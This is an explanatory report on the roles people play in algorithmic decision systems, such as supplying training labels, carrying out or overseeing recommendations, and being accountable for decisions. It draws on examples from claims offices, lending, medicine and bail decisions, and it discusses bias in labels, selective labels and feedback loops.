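# Human roles in decision systems: supplying labels, carrying out or overseeing recommendations, and answering for the decision

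## The three kinds of system and what each asks of people

Benefit offices, banks, hospitals and courts use software to help decide whether to pay a claim, grant a loan, treat a patient or release a defendant. Some people only supplied the past decisions that a model learned from. Others carry out or check what the software proposes, and others decide for themselves and may have to defend the decision afterwards. A person's role depends a good deal on whether the software produces an estimate, a proposed action, or a check on an action somebody has already chosen.

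### From prediction to execution

There are four steps between a case file and its consequences. A prediction estimates something unknown, such as the chance that an applicant earns more than the legal limit. A recommendation proposes an action. A decision commits somebody to an action, and execution carries it out, for example by posting a letter or transferring money.

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution because each can go wrong in its own way. They ask whether a prediction is accurate and fair, and what grounds a recommendation rests on. For a decision, they ask whether the person who adopted the recommendation used judgement or acted by reflex, and whether that person could have chosen otherwise. For execution, they ask about authority and whether anyone can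 undo the result. They offer this as their own synthesis, not as an established standard, but it is useful for finding where a bad outcome began.

The step from prediction to recommendation is the easiest to overlook because a score looks so much like advice. In *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making*, Hüllermeier (2021) explains that a prediction concerns something that doesn't depend on the model, such as tomorrow's weather or whether a patient has a disease. But somebody chooses a therapy, and confirming that it was the best choice would require knowing how the same patient would have fared under every alternative. Unlike a prediction, a recommendation therefore usually has no right answer to compare it with.

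A recommendation requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, as well as a prediction. Let *p* be the estimated probability that an applicant is eligible, *R* the harm of wrongly refusing and *W* the harm of wrongly paying. Refusing has an expected harm of *pR*, and granting has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*, so granting does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *R*). Suppose an applicant has *p* = 0.6. If a wrong refusal counts as three times as bad as a wrong payment, the threshold is 0.25 and the recommendation is to grant. If a wrong payment counts as three times as bad as a wrong refusal, the threshold is 0.75 and the recommendation for the same applicant is to refuse. Data about applicants can't settle these weights, so someone in the office has to choose them. If nobody does so openly, whoever sets the cut-off chooses them by default.

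### One claims office, built three ways

An imaginary office must grant or refuse applications for a hardship payment. Its rules set an income limit and require proof of rent. They also forbid refusing an application for missing papers unless the office has asked for them and waited fourteen days. Caseworkers have decided these applications for years, and the old files still exist.

The office could train a model on those files to make a predictive system, which estimates an unknown fact or future event, or forecasts what a person would decide, without saying what to do. What the model estimates depends on the label, the answer attached to each training example. If the label is the caseworker's past decision, the model estimates how likely a caseworker is to grant the new application. If the label is a recorded outcome, such as whether a later inspection found the claimant ineligible, the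 model estimates something about the claimant. The two estimates can differ widely, and a person who sees only "0.82" on a screen can't tell which one it is. The caseworkers' contribution to this system is mostly past work, and they may never have known that anyone would use their decisions as training data.

The office could instead use a prescriptive system, which proposes an action chosen to serve a stated objective, such as the lowest expected cost of wrong payments and wrong refusals combined. The system might propose to grant, to refuse or to ask for a missing payslip. Hüllermeier points out that it can also recommend a shortlist or a ranking, or abstain. What people then do depends on the office's instructions, even if the software is the same. A clerk who must send whatever letter the system proposes is an executor, a person who carries out the recommended action. A caseworker who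 reads the proposal alongside the file, and can change or stop it, is an overseer.

(The claims office is a partial exception to the point about missing right answers. Where the rules are strict, the correct decision follows from the facts, and an inspector can check it later. The answer key runs out with the discretionary cases, such as a late application from someone who was in hospital.)

The last design is a decision-auditing system, which checks a person's decision against stated norms (explicit rules, constraints or objectives), using only what the office knew at the time. Suppose a caseworker refuses an application because it lacks proof of rent, but the file holds no request for that proof. The system flags the refusal. Two weeks later, a bank record arrives and shows that the applicant earned too much to qualify anyway. The flag stands, because the refusal broke the fourteen-day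 rule on the day the caseworker made it. Because the system ignores later evidence, it also would not flag a caseworker for granting a well-documented claim that turns out to rest on a forged lease.

### The roles side by side

*Prescriptive Artificial Intelligence* (Farias and Moratori, 2025), whose main application is substitutions in professional football, makes a three-way comparison of this kind. The rows below come from the February 2026 version, with the wording shortened.

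| | Predictive AI | Prescriptive analytics | "Prescriptive AI" (here: decision auditing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Forecast events or actions | Recommend actions that optimise an objective | Recommend actions by stated norms and audit decisions by the same norms |
| Method | Statistical learning from past data | Optimisation, simulation, rules or learned models | Rules, symbolic methods or hybrids |
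| Standard of success | Predictive accuracy | Results | Validity given the situation at the time; detection of risk |
| Bias in past decisions | Learns and reproduces it | Reflects whatever objectives the modeller chose | Audits, constrains and exposes it |
| Interpretability | Optional | Often secondary | Required |
| Role of the human | Source of labels | Executor or overseer | Accountable decision-maker |

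Farias and Moratori treat "Prescriptive AI" as a special part of prescriptive analytics, defined by a set of axioms. It recommends before the event and audits afterward. To audit, it reconstructs from the logs what information was available at the time, works out what it would have recommended, and compares that with what the person did. It may use later data to correct a faulty measurement, but not to bring in knowledge of the outcome. Because "Prescriptive AI" and "prescriptive analytics" are similar names for different jobs, this report uses "decision auditing" for checking people's decisions and "prescriptive" for proposing actions.

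*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses "prescriptive" in another sense, for the view that people have limits but choose better with suitable support. Its account of how a system can intervene in a decision is closer to the division above: the system can present information, recommend, or critique a decision that a person proposes. Two groups reached much the same division from different starting points, which is mildly reassuring.

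The bottom row of the table describes what each design assumes about people, which is weaker than a finding about what people do. "Source of labels" fits a model of past decisions. It fits less well when the labels are outcomes, a case Farias and Moratori allow for, because the caseworkers' judgement then affects the labels only indirectly. "Executor or overseer" puts two very different jobs in one cell. "Accountable decision-maker" describes a role that software cannot create on its own, because accountability requires another party entitled to ask for an explanation.

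One person can hold all three roles. A caseworker in the claims office might review forty recommendations in a day, change three and sign all forty decisions. At the end of the month, the office adds those decisions to its training data, so each signature serves as a review, a decision and a label. If the caseworker accepted most of the recommendations without reading them, the office will train the next model largely on the previous model's output, recorded as human judgement. A job title reveals very little of this, so anyone setting up such a post has to find out what the person can change and where the decision goes after they sign it.

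### Degrees of automation and reasons for having a person

Engineers have an older way of describing the division of work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separate four functions that a machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic, so an office might automate the analysis completely and the decision hardly at all. For decisions they use a ten-level scale. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At three successive levels near the middle, it suggests one option, carries out that option if the human approves, or gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts. At the highest level, it acts on its own and ignores the human.

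The scale shows differences of degree that the word "overseer" hides. If the system needs approval, an unread file stays in the queue, but if the system only allows a veto, the same file becomes a refusal when the time runs out. But the scale has no obvious level for a decision-auditing system, where the person chooses first and the machine checks afterwards, and it doesn't specify who must explain the result.

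The law paper *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and identifies nine reasons a lawmaker might want one there. The examples in the right-hand column apply these reasons to the imaginary claims office.

| Role | What the person is there for | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
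| Corrective | Fix factual errors, fit a general result to an unusual case, counter bias | Notices that the "income" was a one-off tax refund |
| Resilience | Take over or shut the system down when it fails | Stops a run that refuses every applicant in one district |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision more legitimate | Writes out the grounds of refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the applicant as a person and not as a data record | Hears the applicant before refusing |
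| Accountability | Carry liability or censure | Signs the decision and defends it on appeal |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody did something about the risks | Appears in the policy as "human review" |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Must open refusals one at a time |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Holds a post that the software could replace |
| Interface | Link the system to its users | Helps applicants through the online form |

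One person can fill several of these roles, and Crootof and colleagues stress that some of them have nothing to do with accuracy. A regulator may want a person present even if that somewhat reduces performance. What counts as success therefore depends on the role. A reviewer who finds no errors in a month may be doing what a friction role requires, but the same record in a corrective role should worry the manager. The three roles in the Farias and Moratori table describe a person's position relative to the system, and the list of nine adds what that person is supposed to achieve.

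Crootof and colleagues also describe a real claims case. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MIDAS to look for fraud. It flagged claimants, sent automated questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, charged people with fraud and, if they did not reply, began to take their tax refunds and wages. No human took part at any point in these cases, so the software's predictions were acted on without review. A later audit found an error rate of 93 per cent. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44 per cent of the fraud allegations were wrong. The reviewers may well have helped, but these figures cannot prove it because the cases that reached a person may have differed from the rest. Even so, 44 per cent is a very high error rate for a role meant to correct mistakes. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every fraud determination, but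 this does not guarantee that the person will check well.

### What "accountable" means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor (a person or an organisation) and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For a caseworker, the forum might be a team leader, an appeal tribunal or an ombudsman. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, in which "accountable" often means responsible or merely conscientious.

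This definition excludes much of what people call accountability. An office that publishes its refusal rates is transparent, but Bovens would not call it accountable until a particular body examines the figures and demands reasons. A manager who tells caseworkers in advance how to treat late applications exercises control but does not ask them to justify what they did. Scholars disagree over whether sanctions are essential. Bovens thinks consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information, but they can be informal and can come from someone other than the forum. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone but get results by exposing failures to those who can.

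Being accountable for an outcome also differs from causing it. The clerk who posts a wrongful refusal helps to cause a family's loss and may owe nobody an explanation, while the head of the office, who never saw the file, may have to explain it to a parliamentary committee. A forum has to find out, among other things, who caused what. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen as saying that accountability involves "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". Sometimes the causes are clear but no person meets the usual conditions for being held responsible, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

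Legal liability is exposure to a legal consequence such as damages or a fine. Liability and accountability often occur separately, because a court is only one of several forums. The office may owe compensation for a refusal that the caseworker never has to discuss with anyone, and the caseworker may lose a promotion over a decision that breaks no law. A duty, such as reading the file or asking for missing proof, exists before anybody acts. A caseworker can have that duty for decades without anyone asking whether they kept it, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense requires that someone can ask.

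A decision-auditing system therefore leaves the claims office with accountable decision-makers only if its flags reach a supervisor who can question the caseworker and act on the answer. If the flags are only filed, the caseworker has duties and a record of breaches but nobody to answer to. The caseworker must also have been able to make the decision. Crootof and colleagues think it may be legitimate to hold a person responsible if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. A caseworker who signs the decision letter but has ninety seconds per file and no access to the applicant's documents lacks at least two of those.

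## Using people's past decisions as training labels

The hardship-payment office can label its old files with past decisions, later outcomes, or a stand-in, which is a recorded quantity used in place of what the office cares about. Each kind of label has different flaws.

| Label | In the claims office | How it goes wrong | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decided | The caseworker granted or refused | The model repeats their consistent mistakes | Check a sample of old decisions against the rules; change one detail of a file and run it again |
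| What happened later | An inspector found the claimant ineligible | Some decisions prevent anyone from seeing the outcome | Count the files with no outcome, separately for grants and refusals |
| A stand-in | Past emergency payments, as a sign of need | The stand-in also reflects who asked for help and who got it | Take people with equal scores and compare their need by another measure |

Hüllermeier warns against treating past decisions as correct answers, even when competent people made them. The decisions reflect those people's preferences and often the circumstances at the time. A college with limited places may reject an applicant it would have admitted in a year with fewer applicants, but the label records only the rejection.

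### A program that copied its selection panel

*A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how St George's Hospital Medical School in London encountered the problem with copied decisions. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing applicants for interview. The school hoped it would also remove inconsistencies between selectors. Franglen studied how staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's grades. By 1982 the computer did all the initial selection.

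The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from ethnic minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Two senior lecturers reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986, and the commission found the school guilty of discrimination. In 1988 a minister told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures.

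Franglen's program used hand-tuned rules rather than modern machine learning, but developers still test imitation models the same way, by their agreement with past decisions. At St George's, the high correlation with the panel's decisions was evidence that the program worked, but it also measured how closely the program copied the panel's discrimination. The make-up of the student body would not have raised suspicion either, because about 12% of the school's students had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Changing only the surname on a form and running the program again would have tested for discrimination more directly.

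In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that a model can match people's decisions without matching their reasons. An essay-grading model may give high marks for sophisticated vocabulary because good essays tend to contain it. Its grades would resemble teachers' until students learned to pad their essays with such words.

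### What imitation cannot correct

Farias and Moratori turn the general worry into a theorem, which they call Imitation Incompleteness. It states that a system trained only to imitate past human decisions cannot, in general, correct systematic biases in those decisions without outside information about norms or about what would have happened otherwise. The theorem has four assumptions:

- The past decisions are independent draws from one human policy, meaning the probabilities with which people choose each action in each situation.
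- The model is flexible enough to match that policy exactly.
- The number of examples grows without limit.
- The examples contain no explicit information about norms or about the results of other choices.

The proof assumes that people's most common choice differs from the best one, as measured by some utility function (a numerical score for how good each action is). With enough examples, the probability the model gives each action converges on the probability that people choose it. Nothing in the data favours the better action, so the model picks the most common one, whereas a system that maximises the utility function directly would pick the better one.

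If two offices had identical files but opposite rules about late applications, training on the files alone would give both the same model, which would be wrong for at least one of them. More data or a larger model would not fix this.

The theorem depends mostly on the fourth assumption, which an office can often avoid. Besides habit, the model could learn from a written rule, a recorded outcome or a few hundred files that an expert has re-decided. The theorem also compares imitation with a system that already has the right utility function, so its guarantee doesn't cover an office that writes down the wrong objective.

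Farias and Moratori then try to quantify the utility lost by imitating people's decisions, but this part of their argument fails. Let *ε* be the difference in utility between the best action and people's usual action in the biased situation, and let *p* be the probability that the situation arises. They claim in a corollary that a system following the right norm gains at least *ε* per decision, on average, over people. They derive a gain of *p*·*ε*, then replace it with *ε* because *p* is greater than zero. But that step requires *p*·*ε* to be at least *ε*, and *p*·*ε* is at most *ε* because a probability can't exceed 1.

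Even *p*·*ε* is too large unless people always make the mistake. Suppose they make it with probability *q* and otherwise choose the best action, and suppose that the system does no better than they do in other situations. Then

average gain per decision = *p* · *q* · *ε*.

With *p* = 0.02, *q* = 0.8 and *ε* = 10, the gain is 0.16, but the corollary's lower bound is 10. An office that relied on the corollary to budget for a new system would expect more than sixty times the benefit it would get. The theorem still holds, because its conclusion is only that a biased situation can make imitation fail, which doesn't depend on how often that situation occurs.

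A model that reproduces the whole mix of people's choices, including the 20% of good ones in the example, can do no better than the people it copies. The corollary also applies this limit to imitating models in general, but the model in the theorem's proof always picks the most common action. In the biased situation, it makes the mistake every time and loses 0.2 per decision on average, compared with 0.16 for the people. In other situations, this rule can make it do better than the people.

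### Noise and bias

Suppose caseworkers repeatedly decide the same kind of file and make the right choice 70% of the time, with random errors. A model that copies their most common choice will always be right. If they instead make the wrong choice 70% of the time, the model will always be wrong. In both cases it agrees with the caseworkers on 70% of the files, so we can't tell from its agreement score whether it has removed their errors or extended them to every file.

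Long before modern machine learning, psychologists found that models trained on experts' judgements could outperform the experts, and called the method judgmental bootstrapping. Lewis Goldberg (1970) built simple statistical models of how clinicians made diagnoses from personality-test results, and the models tended to be more accurate than the clinicians. A formula gives the same answer to the same facts every time, whereas a tired clinician may not. Robyn Dawes, who reviewed such findings in 1979, also found that formulas whose weights had sensible signs but random sizes did about as well as the models of experts, so much of the benefit seems to come from consistency rather than captured expertise.

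In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect among New York City judges, who decide whether defendants go home or to jail while they await trial. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a judge would release a defendant, then simulated releasing defendants in order of that predicted chance. This "predicted judge" did much better than the real judges, even though the real judges could see things the model could not, such as a defendant's demeanour. When the real judges departed from the model's predictions, the results were worse on average. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the judges were responding to noise as if it were useful information.

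A program trained to imitate people's past decisions can average out their inconsistencies, so it can improve on people whose main fault is inconsistency. This averaging is dangerous when the people share a prejudice. If a panel marks women down erratically, some will still get through, but a program fitted to the panel's average grades may mark down every woman.

### The football "ceiling"

Farias and Moratori cite football as evidence that imitating human decisions has a limit. They say models that predict player substitutions level off at about 70% accuracy because they are "merely cloning human choices". The figure comes from *Tactically Maximize Game Advantage by Predicting Football Substitutions Using Machine Learning* (Mohandas, Ahsan and Haider, 2023), which covers 51,738 substitutions in 9,074 matches from five European leagues.

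Mohandas and colleagues trained their models to predict how a substitution turned out rather than what the coach chose. They labelled a substitution positive if the team's goal difference at the end of the match was the same as or better than when the new player came on, and negative if it was worse. The coach's choice was an input, since the models predicted this label mainly from the time, the two teams and the players going on and off. The training examples also contained only substitutions that took place, so a model could not learn from them when a coach would choose not to make one.

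The best model in each league was right about 67% to 70% of the time on substitutions it had not seen. Mohandas and colleagues attribute the modest result partly to overfitting, in which models learn accidental details of their training examples. Some models were almost perfect on those examples but much weaker on new ones. The inputs also lacked players' positions and the strength of the teams, and they could not have included chance events such as a lucky goal in the ninetieth minute. An accuracy of 70% is not informative unless we also know how common the positive label was. If 65% of substitutions had been positive, a model that always guessed "positive" would have scored 65%.

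Suppose a model trained on coaches' choices never exceeded 70% accuracy. The coaches might be using information that the model lacks, such as a player's limp, or they might be inconsistent. Systematic bias is a less likely explanation because it usually makes people easier to predict. A coach who never changes the team before the sixtieth minute, however badly the match is going, may be making a serious mistake, but a model would learn that pattern quickly. Researchers could test for missing information by adding inputs, and for inconsistency by asking several coaches to judge the same recorded moments. To establish bias, they would need to compare the choices with a norm or an outcome, which prediction accuracy does not provide.

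### Stand-ins for what matters

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues documented the best-known failure of a stand-in label in 2019. They examined an algorithm that a healthcare system used to choose patients for an extra-care programme. Its developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs, apparently believing that cost was a reasonable guide to need. But Black patients cost less than equally ill patients who were not Black, because of disparities in who seeks care and who receives it. The algorithm therefore underestimated how much Black patients would benefit from the programme.

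Comparing the health of Black patients and other patients with the same score exposes this fault. If one group is consistently sicker, the score is measuring something other than need. A test of accuracy would not have exposed the fault, because a model could predict costs perfectly and still have it.

Barocas and colleagues question the usual conclusion that the developers simply picked a poor proxy. The healthcare system may have wanted to cut costs regardless of whose health would benefit. If so, the problem was the goal, which the label matched, and a better label would not settle a disagreement about that goal. Anyone reviewing a proxy should therefore ask the organisation what it was trying to achieve before suggesting a replacement.

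When a label is a stand-in, adding inputs can also make a model worse. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) describes a widely shared view that developers should give a model all the data they have, because useful inputs will improve it and useless ones will drop out. This reasoning assumes that the label is right. Suppose police patrol one district heavily and arrest more people there for the same behaviour. Adding the district to a model will improve its predictions of arrests but may make it worse at predicting crime.

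Random errors in labels do less damage than systematic ones. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) explains that a model trained on labels with random errors needs more examples to reach the same performance. Random errors also lower the model's measured accuracy, sometimes without making the model worse, because a correct prediction is counted as wrong when the label is wrong. Systematic errors, such as doctors regularly missing a disease in one group, are harder to deal with because more records of the same kind contain the same errors.

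Offices can now have a language model read old files and supply the labels, which makes the distinction newly important. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows what happens when analysts use such labels to compare two groups. Suppose 10% of the files marked "received help" are wrong, and so are 10% of those marked "no help". If the errors are unrelated to the outcome, the estimated effect of the help shrinks to 80% of its true size. If the language model mostly misses help given to people who fared badly, the estimate can move in either direction, and no simple correction will fix it. The claims office would need people to check a sample of the labels to find out how many are wrong and whether the errors are related to the outcome.

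### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Recorded outcomes have the advantage of concerning the claimant rather than the caseworker's opinion, but the decision often determines whether there is an outcome to record. A lender, for example, never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) describes this problem for machine learning. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that medical statisticians had already known a version of it for decades as verification bias, which arises because doctors give the definitive test only to some patients.

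Suppose 100 loan applicants look alike on paper. Loan officers approve 50 of them, and 45 of those repay. Of the 50 they refuse, 30 would have repaid. The repayment rate in the lender's data is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but the true rate for the whole group is 75 out of 100, or 75%. The officers were using information that wasn't in the file, perhaps from a conversation. A model trained on the file will predict that such applicants repay 90% of the time. A lender that relies on this model to approve all 100 will expect 10 defaults and get 25.

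Testing the model on more of the lender's own records would not help, because those records all have the same gap. Several methods can get around the problem, but each requires an assumption or costs money.

| Remedy | What it relies on | Estimate for the 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Give refused applicants the repayment rate of approved ones with similar files | Officers used no relevant information beyond the file | 90% |
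| Consider every possible result for the refused | Nothing further | Between 45% and 95% |
| Find a lenient officer who approved 90 of 100 similar applicants, of whom 70 repaid | Chance decided which officer saw which applicant | Between 70% and 80% |
| Lend to 10 of the refused, chosen at random | The lender can bear the losses | About 75%, if 6 of the 10 repay |

Kleinberg and colleagues both used similar files and compared lenient with strict decision-makers. Which New York judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers started with people whom lenient judges had released and used a model to select which of them to jail as well. Everyone in this group had a recorded outcome, so the researchers didn't have to guess what jailed people would have done. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, stricter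 judges jailed a share of defendants that was 13.0 percentage points higher and reduced failures to appear in court, the measure of crime in these data, by 18.7%. Jailing by predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of 6.3 points in the share jailed.

Kleinberg and colleagues' larger estimates also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers filled in the missing outcomes using released defendants with similar records. They estimated that the algorithm could cut crime by 24.7% at the same release rate, or jail 41.8% fewer people at the same crime rate. They acknowledge that this method assumes judges saw nothing important beyond the record, an assumption that fails for the loan applicants. The results were broadly similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen, but the 6.3-point result is still better supported.

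Later work is more explicit about what the data can't show. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of answers where decision-makers may have used unrecorded information. It gives a single answer only if outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same record, and every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome recorded. *Hidden Tails* (2026) ranks missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove for the cost of discovering it. A lender could use a ranking like this to decide which experimental loans to make.

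Experts can also supply the missing labels, though this reintroduces the weaknesses of human judgement. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses experts' judgements as labels in cases where they consistently agree. This is sensible if they agree because they know the answer, but at St George's this method would not have screened out a prejudice that the experts shared.

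Doctors may withdraw life support from a patient left comatose by a cardiac arrest if recovery seems unlikely, and then nobody can learn whether the patient would have woken up. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared models trained on different defensible labels for such patients. The models performed about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known, but their predictions differed drastically for the others. A hospital that looked only at the usual performance figures would have no reason to prefer one model, even though the choice could affect who stays on life support. A follow-up, *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), has experts estimate what would have happened to these patients. This at least records the experts' judgement so that other doctors can dispute it.

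### When a system shapes its own labels

These problems get worse once the office uses the system and then retrains it. Suppose a model's forecast matches what caseworkers would decide unaided in 80% of cases. When caseworkers see the forecast, they follow it in three quarters of the cases where they would otherwise have decided differently. The decisions in the new files therefore match the forecast in 95% of cases. Anyone who tests the model on those files will see a large improvement, although the model hasn't changed.

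Outcome labels can also mislead, because acting on a prediction can change the outcome. If a high-risk score leads a doctor to treat a patient early and the treatment works, the record shows a patient who had alarming signs but stayed well. A model retrained on many such records may learn that the signs are harmless. For this reason, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that developers should study a deployed prediction as an intervention that affects decisions and outcomes, not only as a forecast.

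Selective labels can make the feedback loop much stronger. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a deliberately simple example. In lending terms, every applicant would repay, 90% of them are of one type and 10% of another, and the model has a single parameter. Increasing the parameter raises the small group's score and lowers the large group's. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best setting would be zero, and it would accept everybody. But if the parameter starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the small group, sees that all of them repay, and sets the parameter to its maximum when it retrains. It then continues to refuse the 90% of applicants in the large group, who would all have repaid, because its data contain only the small group's repaid loans.

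The model in this example is cruder than any real lender would use, but it shows that retraining on accepted cases can end as far from the right model as the settings allow, even if applicants never change their behaviour. Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping rejected applicants in the calculation and assuming the worst about them, within a plausible range for their chance of repaying. In lending simulations, this performed almost as well as having every label. The method's guarantee depends on the range being correct. It weakens as the range widens, so a range of 0 to 100%, though always correct, gives the lender very little information. The guarantee also weakens as the share of rejected applicants grows.

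The claims office's cheapest protection is to record on each file whether the caseworker saw a forecast before deciding, and to set aside a random sample of files for caseworkers to decide without one. The sample gives the office labels that the current model did not influence, although they still contain any biases the caseworkers have.

### What label-givers can answer for

A caseworker can still explain an old refusal to a team leader or a tribunal after the file has been used as training data, but can't reasonably answer for how a model treats an applicant ten years later. Somebody else chose the label, combined thousands of decisions by different people and set the cut-off, probably without asking or telling the people whose decisions they used. An annotator hired to label files, by contrast, knows what the labels are for, and a supervisor can ask whether the annotator followed the instructions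 and marked doubtful cases as doubtful.

*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) divides responsibility between the people who build a prediction and those who act on it. The builders must deliver a meaningful and robust prediction, along with the information that decision-makers need to use it fairly. The decision-makers are responsible for the decisions and their consequences. This division leaves out people who supplied labels without knowing it, which seems right. The builders should choose whether to use past decisions, outcomes or stand-ins as labels, and should tell the decision-makers what the score estimates and which people are missing from the data.

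The Commission for Racial Equality held that everyone taking part in selection at St George's had a responsibility to find out what the program contained. Many did not know, and those who did failed to report the bias. The selectors worked at the same school as the program's author, so they could have asked. A caseworker has no such opportunity if their old files went to an outside software company and they have never seen the model built from them.

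## Having people carry out recommended actions

Executors, the people who carry out a system's recommendations, start work after the system has proposed an action, whereas caseworkers whose old files train a model finish their part before anyone uses it. How much executors still decide depends on what the designers put into the calculation and on whether the office lets executors depart from the result.

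### From estimates to an action

A prescriptive system needs an objective, which defines a good result, and constraints, which rule some actions out. It estimates the outcome of each remaining action and proposes the one with the best score. *No AI Without PI!* (van der Aalst, 2025) gives the example of a lender that wants to maximise the number of customers who repay minus the number who don't. This objective gives repayments and defaults equal weight, although a lender can lose far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. The clerk who sends out the decisions may never learn that someone chose this weighting.

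In the claims office, suppose an applicant with missing papers has a 60% chance of being eligible. The office counts a wrong refusal as 3 units of harm and a wrong payment as 1.

| Action | Expected harm | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse now | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 | No, because the office hasn't asked for the papers |
| Grant now | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Yes |
| Ask for the papers and wait | 0.25 for the delay, if the papers settle the case | Yes |

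The system recommends asking. For an applicant with only a 5% chance of being eligible, refusing would have the lowest expected harm (0.15), and only the fourteen-day rule would stop the system from proposing it. If the first applicant's landlord were going to evict the family on Friday, waiting might cause 2 units of harm instead of 0.25, and granting would be the better choice. The system can't account for the eviction unless somebody records it.

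Designers can estimate these outcomes from old files by training a separate model for each action and comparing the models' estimates for the new case, which Hüllermeier calls regress-and-compare. This approach has the same weakness as a repayment model trained only on approved loans. Choosing the best of several uncertain estimates also favours estimates that are too optimistic, so recommended actions tend to do somewhat worse than predicted.

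Showing predicted outcomes to the people who carry out recommendations may not help them notice a bad one. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) asked 121 members of the public to decide on loan applications. Each person saw twelve recommendations, four of them wrong. People who also saw the predicted financial result of each option tended to follow the wrong recommendations more often than those who saw only the recommendations. This was a small pilot with no professional lenders, but it suggests that precise figures can encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking it oneself.

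### What the calculation leaves to the executor

Executors sometimes know physical details that a system ignores. At the warehouses of the online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm recommends a box for each order without accounting for items that fold or compress, so workers can sometimes use a smaller box, as Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022) note in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*. Executors may also change the timing of an action. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, Van Donselaar and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 combinations of product and store at a supermarket chain and found that managers regularly placed orders earlier than an automated system advised. Managers may do this because they have better information, or because their incentives differ from the system's objective of minimising cost.

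*From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* (Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs, 2024) uses delivery routes to explain why designers can't write all such knowledge into a tool. Designers usually minimise distance or time because those are the standard objectives, and they rarely consider where the driver wants to stop for lunch. A person planning by hand is unlikely to find the shortest route, so the schedule has some slack that lets the driver adapt. An algorithm can remove that slack without anyone deciding to make the job harder. People who do the work repeatedly also learn about exceptions and borderline cases that they might not think to mention to a designer.

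Executors may also have to explain an action to the people it affects, even if nobody has explained it to them. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 US workers, including five bank employees whose employers used automated underwriting to approve or deny loans. The paper calls such an employee an "explainer-of-record". One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer had two clients in very similar situations, one of whom had referred the other. The system approved one and denied the other, and the loan officer could do little but apologise.

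Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies followed a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance. They thought the system had missed important context, but they had few ways to add it or change the result. The employees wanted to know which facts had led to a denial and what a customer could change. A general explanation of how the model works wouldn't have told them that. With only five participants, the study can't show how common the problem is, and Lee and colleagues didn't interview customers. Still, a claims office could avoid the problem quite cheaply by printing the deciding facts on each recommendation and giving clerks a way to send a case back.

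### Compliance or discretion

Requiring people to follow recommendations helps an office treat similar cases alike. It also makes a plan easier to evaluate, because nobody can blame a bad result on staff who ignored it. Compliance matters most when jobs depend on one another. A supply-chain analyst told Lee and colleagues that people who ignored the scheduling system's output disrupted everyone else's work.

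Discretion protects against events and errors the designers did not foresee. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, mention unsupervised pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of other products for a penny each. Discretion also lets people use information the system lacks, but it lets them act on habit and prejudice too. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether people do better or worse than the system when they depart from its recommendations.

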